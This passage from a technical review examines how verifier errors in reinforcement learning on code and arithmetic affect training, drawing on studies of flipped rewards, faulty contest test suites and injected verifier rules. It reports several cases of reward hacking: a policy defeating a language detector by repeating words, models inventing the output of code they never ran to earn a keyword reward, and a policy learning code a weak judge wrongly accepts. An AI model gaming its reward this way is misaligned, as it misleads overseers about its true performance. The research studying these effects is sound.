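The timing of the measurement probably also helps explain why 30% flips, where the factor is 0.4, lowered scores by only two points. The clean runs reached their best scores at about step 209 on average, before the last evaluations at steps 239 and 259, so a slower run had time to catch up. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the clean model was still improving at the end, so slower learning showed up as lower accuracy.

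The flips also never changed the −0.25 penalty for a program outside a proper code block. Before training, the models often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so they could improve their scores by learning to finish. The penalty still provided this training signal at p = 0.5. Plesner and colleagues could not separate improvements in formatting from improvements in programming, so the models may tolerate fewer wrong verdicts about correctness than the scores suggest.

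### The closest test of false negatives alone

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations between 5% and 50%. With false positives at 5%, Qwen3 8B's best score stayed between 0.891 and 0.900 as false negatives rose from 5% to 50%. Training with clean rewards averaged 0.900. Taken at face value, this would mean that a verifier can reject half of all correct programs with almost no effect on the model's best score.

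The experiment produces false negatives in a way that makes them unusually harmless. For each group, one random draw decides whether to turn every pass into a failure, and a second, independent draw decides whether to turn every failure into a pass. If only one of these changes is made, the group's rewards are all 0 or all 1, so the advantages vanish, apart from those due to the formatting penalty. If both are made, every reward in the group is flipped.

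With false negatives at 50% and false positives at 5%, 47.5% of groups keep their correct advantages, 50% lose them and 2.5% have them reversed. The run resembles clean training that discards half of its groups. It accepts or rejects all the correct programs in a group together, so its false negatives never favour one of them over another.

The design cannot compare the two kinds of error either, because exchanging their rates leaves the probabilities of kept, lost and reversed advantages the same. A run with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives should therefore, on average, match one with the rates swapped. The best scores for these two runs were 0.896 and 0.878. Across the grid, such pairs differ by up to 2.6 points, and the direction of the difference varies. Since every setting used the same single random seed, these differences give a rough idea of how much of the variation across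 the grid is due to chance.

In the corner of the grid where the false positive and false negative rates are both 50%, the verdicts on average carry no information about correctness. Yet the best score there was 0.781, against 0.487 for the untrained model. Picking the best checkpoint inflates this score, but a large part of the improvement in this set-up may still not depend on correct verdicts, so the formatting penalty may matter a lot.

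### Errors made by a model

In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runner with a language model, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the trained policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

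Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results, so frequent false negatives don't explain why training with the smaller judge failed. The smaller judge approved more failing code, but each judge scored the programs of the policy it had trained, and each condition had one run, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of false positives. A judge's error rate alone can be a poor guide to training results. The policy trained with the smaller judge did much worse than policies trained with 40% of their groups flipped at random. Unlike random flips, a judge's mistakes can depend on the code, and a policy can learn to produce code that the judge wrongly accepts.

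### The same experiment in mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards for mathematics problems, using PPO instead of GRPO. For each selected question, all four answers received the opposite reward. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without flipping. Training collapsed when rewards were flipped for 50% of questions.

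This tolerance depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero accuracy at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The Qwen model may have needed little information from the rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" and ignored the answer, Qwen still peaked at 70.21% before declining.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together because they expected flipping each answer's reward separately to do little except slow training. They did not test this. Plesner and colleagues compared the two methods using GRPO and found separate flips more harmful. The choice of algorithm may explain some of the disagreement, because Lv and colleagues used PPO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide rewards by the standard deviation of a small group.

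The training recipe also affects how much random reward errors reduce performance. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues measured drops of 0.2 to 30.7 points when rewards were flipped independently, in a set-up with a KL penalty and no limit on policy changes. Restoring the limit recovered about six points in a short trial.

### Why the tolerance does not carry over to a faulty test

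Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. Their runs used 48 problems per step, so each of the 374 problems came up about 33 times in 260 steps. At a 20% flip rate, a typical problem had wrong rewards about seven of those times. The chance that a given problem had wrong rewards more often than right ones was about 1 in 18,000. If they had instead chosen 20% of the problems once and flipped their rewards permanently, about 75 problems would have had wrong rewards every time.

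An over-specified test is a permanent error of this sort, but it affects only some correct programs. A correct program that the test rejects, such as the sorting program in the first section's example, gets the same reward as a wrong program every time the problem comes up. If the test instead rejected correct programs at random 20% of the time, the sorting program's reward would average 0.8 over many attempts, well above that of a wrong program.

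Symmetric flips are a separate problem because they add false positives as well as false negatives. Flipping 20% of verdicts lowers J to 0.6, while rejecting 20% of correct programs lowers it only to 0.8, so a symmetric experiment can make purely random false negatives look worse than they are. Whole-table flips also give wrong programs higher rewards than correct ones, which an over-specified test does not do unless wrong programs pass it more often. The flip rate that a model tolerates is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the false-negative rate it would tolerate from a real test suite.

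Persistent test errors do not necessarily cause serious harm either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* argues that natural test errors persist and so do not average out as redrawn flips do. In the paper, Gupta and Joshi study false positives in small code models and report that these errors inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems.

Experiments with wrong answer keys in mathematics come closer to permanent false negatives, since a wrong key rejects the right answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of keys replaced, most models performed nearly as well as they did with correct keys. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science questions, but Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement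 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, reports that models trained on wrong keys showed signs of collapse on the AIME competition problems after 400 steps, while the model trained on correct keys kept improving. Newer variants of GRPO did not help.

A wrong answer key rejects the correct answer and rewards a wrong one, so these experiments mix false negatives with false positives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce the wrong answer only if the policy sometimes produces it. If it never does, every reward in the group is 0 and the group contributes no gradient. When a problem accepts only one form of the answer, a wrong key rejects every correct solution, but a programming task usually has many correct solutions, and a faulty test can reward some of them while rejecting others.

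## Experiments with rules that always reject the same kind of correct answer

If a test always rejects one kind of correct program, a policy can in principle recover by writing another kind. In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues examined whether policies do this by training models against verifiers that consistently rejected correct answers with a chosen feature, and tracking the models' true accuracy throughout training. They used arithmetic instead of code because a sum has one exact answer, so a simple program can calculate the oracle reward for every response.

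### The arithmetic task and the injected rules

Each question is an addition and subtraction problem with three to six decimal numbers, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. The questions come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems automatically. Egashira and colleagues set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. The models are prompted to reason step by step and put their final answer in a box, and the verifier checks the boxed number.

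Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B each trained for 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned in the first section. Each step used 64 new questions and four answers to each, for a total of 128,000 answers per run. Since no question came up twice, a model could only learn a general habit, not memorize what the verifier accepted for a particular question.

Three kinds of rule produced false negatives:

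- Random rejection, which gave each correct answer a 20% or 50% chance of a zero reward.
- Rejection by format. One version rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, the mark that opens a displayed formula in the typesetting language LaTeX. The other rejected correct answers that did not contain it. Models trained with an accurate verifier commonly used this mark.
- Rejection by language, which gave a zero to every answer that langdetect, a language-identification library, classified as English.

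Wrong answers always received zero under these rules, so the rules produced no false positives. Separate runs used rules that accepted wrong answers.

### What the format rules and random rejection did

After training, Egashira and colleagues gave most of the models 500 new questions and sampled 16 answers to each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
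|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
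| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The rule against `\[` lowered either model's score by at most half a point. The models first stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic much as they would have with an accurate verifier. Egashira and colleagues call this outcome a delay, meaning that accuracy is lower at first than with clean rewards but eventually reaches a similar level.

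A policy cannot avoid random rejection in this way, and at a 50% rate OLMo finished 13.5 points below its clean result. Egashira and colleagues still say that moderate random noise delays learning without significantly affecting final performance, while Gupta and Joshi list this run as ending lower. The experiment can't show whether more training would have closed the gap, because the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks it towards zero by the last step. Accuracy would have levelled off around then even if the model still had more to learn.

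OLMo's loss fits the earlier prediction that random false negatives do more harm than false positives once a policy solves most of its tasks. OLMo reached 87.4% with 50% random false positives, which give the same Youden index. Qwen, however, did slightly better with false negatives (84.1%) than with false positives (82.2%). Qwen also had less to learn, because before training it got 53.3% right at a lower sampling temperature, which favors likelier words, while OLMo got 28.3%.

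A systematic rule could hurt performance even when it was easy to satisfy. OLMo only had to add a formatting mark to satisfy the rule that required `\[`, but it ended about nine points below its clean result. Each of the two format rules rejects the correct answers that the other accepts, so their initial false-negative rates add up to 100%, and OLMo may have started with a higher rate under this one.

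Egashira and colleagues also saw delays from both random noise and systematic false negatives when they used two other training algorithms, Dr. GRPO and SAPO, and when they trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo. They trained the largest model for only 250 steps, and its delayed runs were further behind the clean run when training stopped. A delay can therefore reduce final performance when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger reduction in mathematics, where Cai and colleagues trained a model with false negatives that depended on the answer's format. The model scored 20.4 without a correction for the errors and 31.2 with one.

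### Rejecting every answer in English

The language rule was the most extreme case. Both models normally answered in English, so the false-negative rate began close to 1 and the models had almost no reward to learn from. The rate soon fell and accuracy then rose, but later than under the format rules, because the models had to find an accepted form before they could improve at arithmetic.

As with the order-preserving programs earlier, the policy can recover from such a start only if it sometimes produces an accepted answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is both correct and accepted. With 256 answers per step, the policy would produce one about every four steps, and each would make the accepted form more common. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would produce only one or two in the whole run.

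Qwen avoided the false negatives by learning to answer in Chinese, which satisfied the rule as written. OLMo kept using English words but repeated them in a way that stopped langdetect from classifying the text as English. The false-negative rate fell in both cases, so a falling rate alone would not show whether a policy had met the verifier's extra requirement, as Qwen did, or exploited a flaw in how the verifier checked it, as OLMo did.

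The oracle reward checked only whether the number was right, so it gave full credit to a Chinese answer to an English question and to an answer padded with repeated words. A user would probably consider both worse than the answers they replaced.

### Why false positives did more damage

Let R be the average reward from the faulty verifier and R* the oracle reward, both for the same policy. A verifier that makes only one kind of error can be wrong in only one direction:

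$$R \le R^* \;\text{ (false negatives only)}, \qquad R \ge R^* \;\text{ (false positives only)}$$

Under the English rule, a policy with an average reward of 0.8 must be at least 80% accurate, because only correct answers earn any reward. Accuracy can still dip for a while, as in the earlier example with three kinds of program, but it can't stay low while the reward rises to a high level. False positives remove this lower bound on accuracy, because a policy can then earn a reward of 1 on every question while getting every sum wrong.

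Egashira and colleagues observed two such failures. In the first, a plateau, accuracy rises but settles below the clean level. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rewards were then equal, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect because the models began otherwise ordinary solutions with it.

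The second failure is a collapse, in which accuracy eventually falls. To earn the reward for "python", the models wrote Python-like code that was never executed, then made up its output. These answers were usually wrong, so training reinforced a habit that conflicted with solving the problem. The word "python" was rare at first, so the initial false-positive rate was low. By contrast, the English rule rejected nearly every correct answer at the start but only delayed learning.

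Real test suites often make both kinds of error, and their combined effect can be hard to predict. In one pair of runs, the verifier accepted answers containing "Certainly" but rejected everything in English. Qwen was only delayed, because switching to Chinese also stopped it from writing "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely under the same rules.

### When the policy has no accepted form to find

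Egashira and colleagues note an exception to the pattern of delay. They argue, from reasoning rather than from a training run, that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, performance there will at best plateau because no response earns a reward. This is the same situation as the mistyped expected output in the first section, which makes every correct program fail.

A policy may also lack an alternative because the question determines the form of the answer. Xin measured the correlation between verifier errors within a group and found it was only 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces, but 0.69 for answers with square roots. A trailing space can appear in one answer and not the next, so a group is likely to include an accepted version for comparison, while a verifier that mishandles roots may reject the whole group. Question difficulty again complicates the comparison, but the contrast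 suggests that policies can more easily learn to avoid rejections caused by style than rejections caused by a form the question requires.

### Alternating with a trusted verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, which replaces the faulty verifier with an accurate one at regular intervals. With the accurate verifier used once every 10 steps, learning was delayed in the cases where it had previously plateaued. In the collapsing case, the same schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing it required using the accurate verifier every second step.

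In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then approved nearly everything, so the training steps it scored contributed almost no gradient, and the model in effect learned only from the steps scored accurately.

All these runs used false-positive rules, so they don't show how well alternation works against false negatives. Alternation should help where the faulty verifier rejects a whole domain, since the steps with an accurate verifier would supply the missing rewards. It might do little to preserve a style that the faulty verifier rejects, because an accurate verifier rewards the rejected and accepted styles equally, so its steps would not systematically reverse a shift towards the accepted one.

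### How far the results carry over to code

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model on code with consistent false negatives as the only injected errors. Egashira and colleagues name code generation as a next step. They cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which verification errors introduced into code training harmed performance, but write that such studies do not isolate the effects of different systematic patterns. In the code experiments described in the previous section, Plesner and colleagues redrew their flips at each encounter, so the errors were not consistent, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* covers false positives.

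*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a training loop in which the answer key always omits about half of the valid answers. The key also accepts invalid answers, which made up about 18% of the trained policy's answers, so the results combine the effects of both errors.

Without a direct experiment, the case for expecting only a delay in code depends on how similar code is to the arithmetic setting. The arithmetic rules were the same for every question, so once Qwen had earned a few rewards for answering in Chinese, the habit worked on all the remaining questions. Some faults in code tests also apply across a whole dataset, such as a comparison that rejects extra spaces. But many over-specified tests each require a different detail, such as a particular private method name, and learning one does not help with the next task.

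The model also has to be able to find the accepted form. Both models could already write answers with or without the LaTeX mark, and Qwen could already write Chinese. A model is much less likely to guess a function name that the task doesn't state, and it has far fewer chances to do so, because only attempts at that task count. Zhang and colleagues found that, on repository tasks their model had never solved before training, the average training reward stayed at 0.8% where the tests reject correct fixes. For such tasks, the whole-domain exception is a better guide than the English rule.

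Even when a policy learns to switch to answers the test accepts, the switch may do more harm in code than it did in arithmetic, where any accepted answer still had to contain the right number. In the first section's example, the test rejects Program B, which uses sets, and accepts Program A, which searches the second list again for every value in the first and is much slower on long lists. A policy that switches from B to A earns more reward but writes worse code. A faster program that preserves order would also pass, but it would earn the same reward as A, so training does not favor it.

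## Faulty and generated tests in programming-contest training data

Datasets of contest problems contain consistent, unintended false negatives that are unusually easy to find. Contest sites have judged large numbers of human solutions, and many are public along with their verdicts. A researcher can run the solutions judged correct on a dataset's tests and count how many fail. The same check is much harder for repository tasks, which usually come with only one known-correct fix.

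Datasets need their own tests because contest sites rarely release theirs. Codeforces, for example, truncates tests longer than about 400 characters when it displays them. Developers therefore alter the inputs they have or ask a language model for new ones, which introduces many of the faults described below.

### Auditing a test suite with judged solutions

The benchmark paper *AetherCode* (2025) uses the standard measure, the true positive rate or recall, which is the share of correct solutions that a test suite accepts. The false-negative rate is one minus this share. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the suite accepts.

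If a test suite accepts 90 of 100 correct solutions, its estimated false-negative rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. *AetherCode* combines automatic test generation with expert editing and reports tests that classify every solution in its collection correctly. Even accepting all of 100 independent correct solutions to a single problem would be compatible with a false-negative rate of up to about 3%.

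The audit's accuracy depends on its labels, which come from the contest site's own tests. Wang and colleagues describe a Codeforces submission that passes all the official tests but prints 2 instead of the correct 3 on one of their generated inputs. An audit that uses the site's verdicts as labels would count this as a false negative, even though the generated test correctly rejects the program.

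The result also depends on who wrote the programs. People wrote these solutions for the original judge, often knowing its conventions, so a test suite could be more or less accurate on them than on a model's code.

### How often contest datasets reject correct solutions

CodeContests, a dataset that DeepMind released with AlphaCode, shows how an attempt to stop tests from accepting wrong programs can make them reject correct ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the original tests let too many wrong programs through. The developers created more tests by mutating existing inputs and dropped poorly covered problems from the evaluation sets, and the estimated false-positive rate fell from 62% to 4%.

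However, mutation doesn't take the problem's rules into account, so it can produce invalid inputs, such as the cyclic graph in the first section. Wang and colleagues wrote programs to check the inputs against the limits in each problem statement. Of 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, 0.79 million (67.1%) were valid.

Wang and colleagues then audited the suites for 10,166 problems, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. The audit covered 1.72 million submissions and took more than 300 million program runs. On over 4,000 of the problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. The Youden index of such a suite is between −0.1 and 0.1, so its verdicts barely distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. They blame invalid inputs and the lack of custom checkers for problems with several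 valid answers.

The invalid tests must be concentrated in certain problems, or many of them must be harmless. CodeContests has about 100 tests per problem. If a third of them were invalid at random, nearly every problem would have dozens of invalid tests, yet nearly all correct submissions pass on many problems. Some input formats are easier to break than others.

To build their replacement dataset, CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had one language-model agent write a program to generate test inputs and another write a program to validate them. Invalid inputs went back to the first agent with an error message. A third agent chose or wrote a checker for the output. With about 98 tests per problem, the tests correctly judged at least 90% of correct submissions and at least 90% of incorrect ones for almost twice as many problems as before. With only 25 tests per problem, the number of such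 problems still rose by over 80%, so most of the improvement came from the quality of the tests rather than their number.

The repair introduces some new errors. A validator can miss a constraint in the problem statement, and Wang and colleagues have no automatic way to catch this. The checker agent makes most of its mistakes on problems with several valid answers, usually by rejecting a correct one.

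He et al. audited ten programs from each of three models for each of 1,253 problems, and ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They obtained the true verdicts on the models' programs by running AtCoder's official tests or submitting the code to Codeforces. The table shows their results converted to false-negative rates and averaged over four difficulty bands. HardTests is their own dataset.

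| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 21.0% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21.1% | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 11.0% | 3.5% |
| People | 19.2% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

How often a test suite rejects people's correct programs does not reliably predict how often it rejects a model's. TACO's tests rejected GPT-4o's correct programs more often than people's, while the HardTests suites rejected GPT-4o's half as often as people's.

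One of TACO's false negatives involves a problem whose answer is T divided by X, with an allowed error of one thousandth. A Qwen model wrote a program that prints the quotient to ten decimal places. The program passes all the official tests, but TACO rejects it because the output text doesn't match a stored answer. HardTests uses a judging function that calculates the quotient and accepts any printed number close enough to it.

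These rates probably overstate the errors on model-written Codeforces programs. He and colleagues submitted half of the programs on problems where the three datasets disagreed, but only 5% of those on problems where they agreed, and computed the rates from the combined results. Programs that at least one dataset misjudged are therefore overrepresented, unless the researchers corrected for this.

Even so, a rate of 10% to 14% for CodeContests seems low compared with 4,000 problems whose tests reject almost everything. The difference may come from the samples. He et al. only used problems for which their own pipeline had produced tests, and the pipeline requires human solutions to agree on the outputs. That would exclude many problems with awkward inputs or several valid answers. For AtCoder problems, they also had to recreate the CodeContests tests from the published description. *CodeHacker*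 (2026) filters further, removing invalid inputs from every dataset before comparing them, which makes the comparison of coverage fairer but hides one of the main causes of false negatives. An error rate for CodeContests therefore means little unless the reader knows which problems, tests and checkers the audit used.

### What models gained from training on better tests

Both teams also trained models on their repaired tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning and then trained it with DAPO. They measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, averaging over 15 answers per problem.

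| LiveCodeBench problems | CodeContests | CodeContests+ | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | +0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | +2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | +1.1 |

The differences are small given that about two-fifths of the dataset's audited suites were useless. One likely reason is that DAPO discards groups in which every program fails, so the broken problems would waste computation without teaching the model anything wrong.

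Wang and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of which problems the two runs used. In one place, they write that both runs used the same problems. In another, they write that the improved run used a high-quality subset of problems whose tests judged at least 90% of each kind of submission correctly, while the other run used the original CodeContests. If the second account is right, part of the gain could come from the choice of problems.

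He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice with GRPO on the same set of about 5,000 problems, which appear in both TACO and HardTests. They changed only the tests between runs and evaluated both trained models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

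The 2.5-point difference on the first attempt is fewer than three of the 105 problems. The difference within ten attempts is more convincing, at about eight problems. But each dataset had only one training run, and each score comes from the checkpoint with the best validation reward in the first 100 steps.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false negatives, because HardTests catches more bugs too. Among the 7B Qwen model's programs in the audit, 61% of those that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 79% of those that passed HardTests. A run that corrected only the false rejections would separate the two effects.

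### The AceReason-Nemotron ablation

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, tried to show the harm from false negatives directly by adding faulty problems to training. Their usual training set had 8,520 aggressively filtered contest problems. For the experiment, they added problems whose tests they could not verify and problems whose official solution failed some tests. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

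The model stopped improving early, at a point Chen and colleagues call sub-optimal. In a separate run, they added problems whose tests let wrong programs pass, and accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through training.

Their explanation for the early plateau is that the model discards correct algorithms on the faulty problems. When a later problem calls for one of these algorithms, the model no longer finds it. This is plausible for some kinds of faulty test, but not for all of them. GRPO can only push a correct program down if another program in the group gets a higher reward. Whether one does depends on why the official solution failed:

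| Why the official solution fails | Programs that pass | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| The input is invalid and the stored answer is meaningless | Usually none | No gradient |
| The stored answer is wrong | Wrong programs that make the same mistake | Rewards the mistake and penalizes correct programs |
| The test stores one of several valid answers | Correct programs that print that answer | Favours some correct programs over others |
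| The time limit is too short | Faster correct programs | Favours speed, perhaps more than the problem requires |

The third row fits the explanation best. The two standard ways to find a topological order are repeatedly removing a node that no arrow points to and using depth-first search. They often print different valid orders. If the test stores the output of the first method, training penalizes depth-first search, which the model needs for many other graph problems. Chen and colleagues normally exclude problems with several valid answers for this reason.

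In the second row, correct algorithms also receive a negative advantage, but only because the test accepts a wrong program. If one program in a group of eight makes the same mistake as the stored answer, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, including the correct ones, get −0.38 each.

Problems whose tests reject every program are unlikely to explain the plateau alone. They take up places in each batch of 128 problems, which slows training, but the model would still learn what it did before from the sound problems. The early plateau suggests that at least some of the added problems gave misleading rewards. Chen and colleagues describe the added problems only as a group, so the ablation doesn't show whether those rewards came from rejecting correct programs or accepting wrong ones. Problems with unverified tests could have either fault or neither, and they may also differ from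 the original 8,520 in difficulty or clarity.

A follow-up could settle much of this by saving the programs that pass the faulty tests and rerunning them on reliable tests. If most of the programs were wrong, false positives would be the better explanation.

### More tests catch more bugs but reject more correct code

When a program must pass every test, adding a test can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. This can lower the false-positive rate, but it can also raise the false-negative rate. A larger suite is therefore better only if the new tests catch enough bugs to justify the correct programs they reject.

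He and colleagues measured this trade-off by building their suites in stages. At first, each suite contained only small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. They then added inputs from model-written generator programs, including some designed to make slow or careless solutions fail. On the 7B Qwen model's programs, the false-negative rate rose only from 7.7% to 8.3%, while the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 42% to 79%. On GPT-4o's programs, the false-negative rate rose from 2.3% to 3.5%, and the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 81% to 93%.

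*CodeContests-O* (2026), however, reports that using the larger versions of CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong solutions rejected to 89.35% but failed to keep acceptance of correct solutions high. Wang and colleagues had found that the larger versions had accurate tests for more problems. Both findings can be true because the first is an average over solutions and the second counts problems above an accuracy threshold.

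A test generator scored only on catching bugs can maximize its score by writing a test with an impossible expected output, which rejects every program, including correct ones. To penalize such tests, the score also has to depend on whether known-correct programs pass. The Youden index would do this, since it is 0 for a test that rejects every program, the same as for one that accepts every program.

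*CodeContests-O* uses feedback to revise its tests over several rounds. Because it can remove poor tests as well as add harder ones, it can lower both error rates at once. The false-negative rate, the share of solutions labelled correct that the tests reject, fell from 14.0% to 10.6%. The false-positive rate fell from 10.6% to 9.1%, and the Youden index rose from about 0.75 to 0.80. The improvement will carry over to new programs only if the tests are not overfitted to the solutions that guided the revisions.

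*Klear-CodeTest* (2025), another generator for reinforcement learning on code, evaluates its tests with the same two rates and reports the best results of the suites it compared for C/C++, Python 2 and Python 3. Covering several languages is useful because formatting and running time differ between them, so a suite that works well for C++ could still reject correct Python programs.

How a model generates test inputs also matters. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared tests that a model wrote directly with tests from programs that the model wrote using a library for generating contest data. Known-correct solutions had a pass rate of 77.4% on the directly written tests and 87.9% on the program-generated ones. Candidate solutions also disagreed more on the program-generated tests, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that those tests were better at exposing bugs.

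### Deciding which tests to remove

When a new test rejects a solution labelled correct, either the test or the solution could be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* adds a third possibility, that the whole problem is unsuitable.

A rule that deletes every test that rejects a solution labelled correct would remove valid tests along with faulty ones. It would have removed both of the paper's examples from the first section, the test with overly heavy inputs and the valid test that exposed real bugs. Auditing with more solutions makes losing valid tests more likely. If 2% of the solutions labelled correct contain a bug that the contest site missed, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one buggy solution, and the rule would then delete every test that reveals the bug.

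*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* uses a more gradual procedure:

1. Run the human solutions on the original tests to confirm their labels.
2. Have a model write ten input generators per problem, take 15 inputs from each, and keep an input only if the human solutions agree on the output.
3. Remove tests that cause too many timeouts or crashes, then solutions that the remaining tests contradict, and problems that have few correct solutions or accept too many wrong ones.

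The second step guards against inputs with no sensible answer, because correct programs tend to handle them differently. It also tends to remove inputs with several valid answers. In the third step, a solution can lose its label while the test is kept. The developers added 430,215 correctness tests before the third step, whose filtering left 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems. The procedure discards a lot of usable data to get more reliable verdicts.

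Other teams remove whole problems when a strong model cannot solve them. Chen and colleagues dropped problems on which DeepSeek-R1 failed all eight attempts. Wu and colleagues dropped those on which GPT-5 passed none of the tests, which removed about 37% of their problems. These rules catch test suites that reject everything, but they can easily miss a suite that rejects most correct programs. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 writes a correct program 80% of the time and the tests reject nine out of ten correct programs. Each attempt then has an 8% chance of passing, so all eight fail only 51% of the time, and the problem stays in the dataset almost half the time. The same rule also removes 43% of sound problems that the model solves one time in ten.

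Chen and colleagues also dropped problems whose answers need a special checker. This avoids many false negatives, but the trained model gets no practice on a common type of problem. In contrast, He and colleagues kept such problems and had GPT-4o write a judging function for each one, which they needed for 25.4% of their dataset. They still could not produce tests for about 18% of the problems they tried. In 6.6% of cases, all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong.

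After cleaning its problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* tested whether the additional correctness tests helped in training. All runs used the same pool of about 1,000 problems. The table shows how often the trained models solved a LiveCodeBench problem on the first attempt. CWM is a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta.

| Model | Original tests | With added correctness tests |
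|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| CWM 32B | 56.4% | 55.3% |

With the added tests, accuracy fell slightly for all three models, but the drops are close to the variation the paper estimates between repeated training runs on its own benchmark. Since the developers had already checked the original tests against human solutions, neither run should have contained many false negatives. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of catching extra bugs than about the harm from rejecting correct code. The LiveCodeBench evaluation was also poorly suited to showing a benefit because it ignored time limits, and the models trained with the added tests usually wrote faster programs.

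### Wrong expected outputs and partial credit

All the audits so far use real contest problems, for which human solutions or official verdicts are available. Wu and colleagues train on problems that models invented, which have neither. They run several model-written solutions on each input and store the most common output as the expected one. To see how often this vote goes wrong, they tried it on 500 problems from a verified part of TACO, keeping 20 tests per problem. With eight solutions voting, 5.27% of the expected outputs were wrong. (Wu and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but a wrong expected output makes the test reject correct programs.)

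The effect on training depends on how the reward combines the tests. Suppose that each input has only one correct output and that errors on different tests are independent. The probability that all 20 expected outputs are right is

$$(1 - 0.0527)^{20} \approx 0.34$$

If a program must pass every test, about 66% of the problems would reject every correct program. With ten tests per problem, the figure would be 42%. A small error rate per test produces a much larger one per problem, and the rate per problem rises with the number of tests.

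Wu and colleagues instead set the reward to five times the fraction of tests that a program passes, with a penalty of −2 for code that is missing or does not compile. A correct program would earn 4.74 on average rather than 5.

Partial credit can recover the whole training signal for a single problem. Suppose that one of the 20 expected outputs is wrong and a group contains four correct programs, which pass 19 tests, and four wrong ones, which pass ten. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every program gets a reward of 0, so the group provides no training signal. With partial credit, the correct programs get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, the same as with accurate tests.

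Partial credit does not help if a wrong program makes the same mistake as the vote. If the mistake affects only one of the 20 tests, the wrong program passes all 20 and a correct one passes 19. In a group with four of each, GRPO gives the wrong programs an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1, with or without partial credit, because it divides by the standard deviation and so ignores the size of the difference. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so partial credit would make the push in the wrong direction 20 times smaller.

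This situation may be fairly common with voted outputs. The vote gives a wrong output when enough of the models that wrote the solutions make the same mistake, and the policy may well make it too. Wu and colleagues first fine-tune their policy on solutions from the same kinds of model that vote on the tests.

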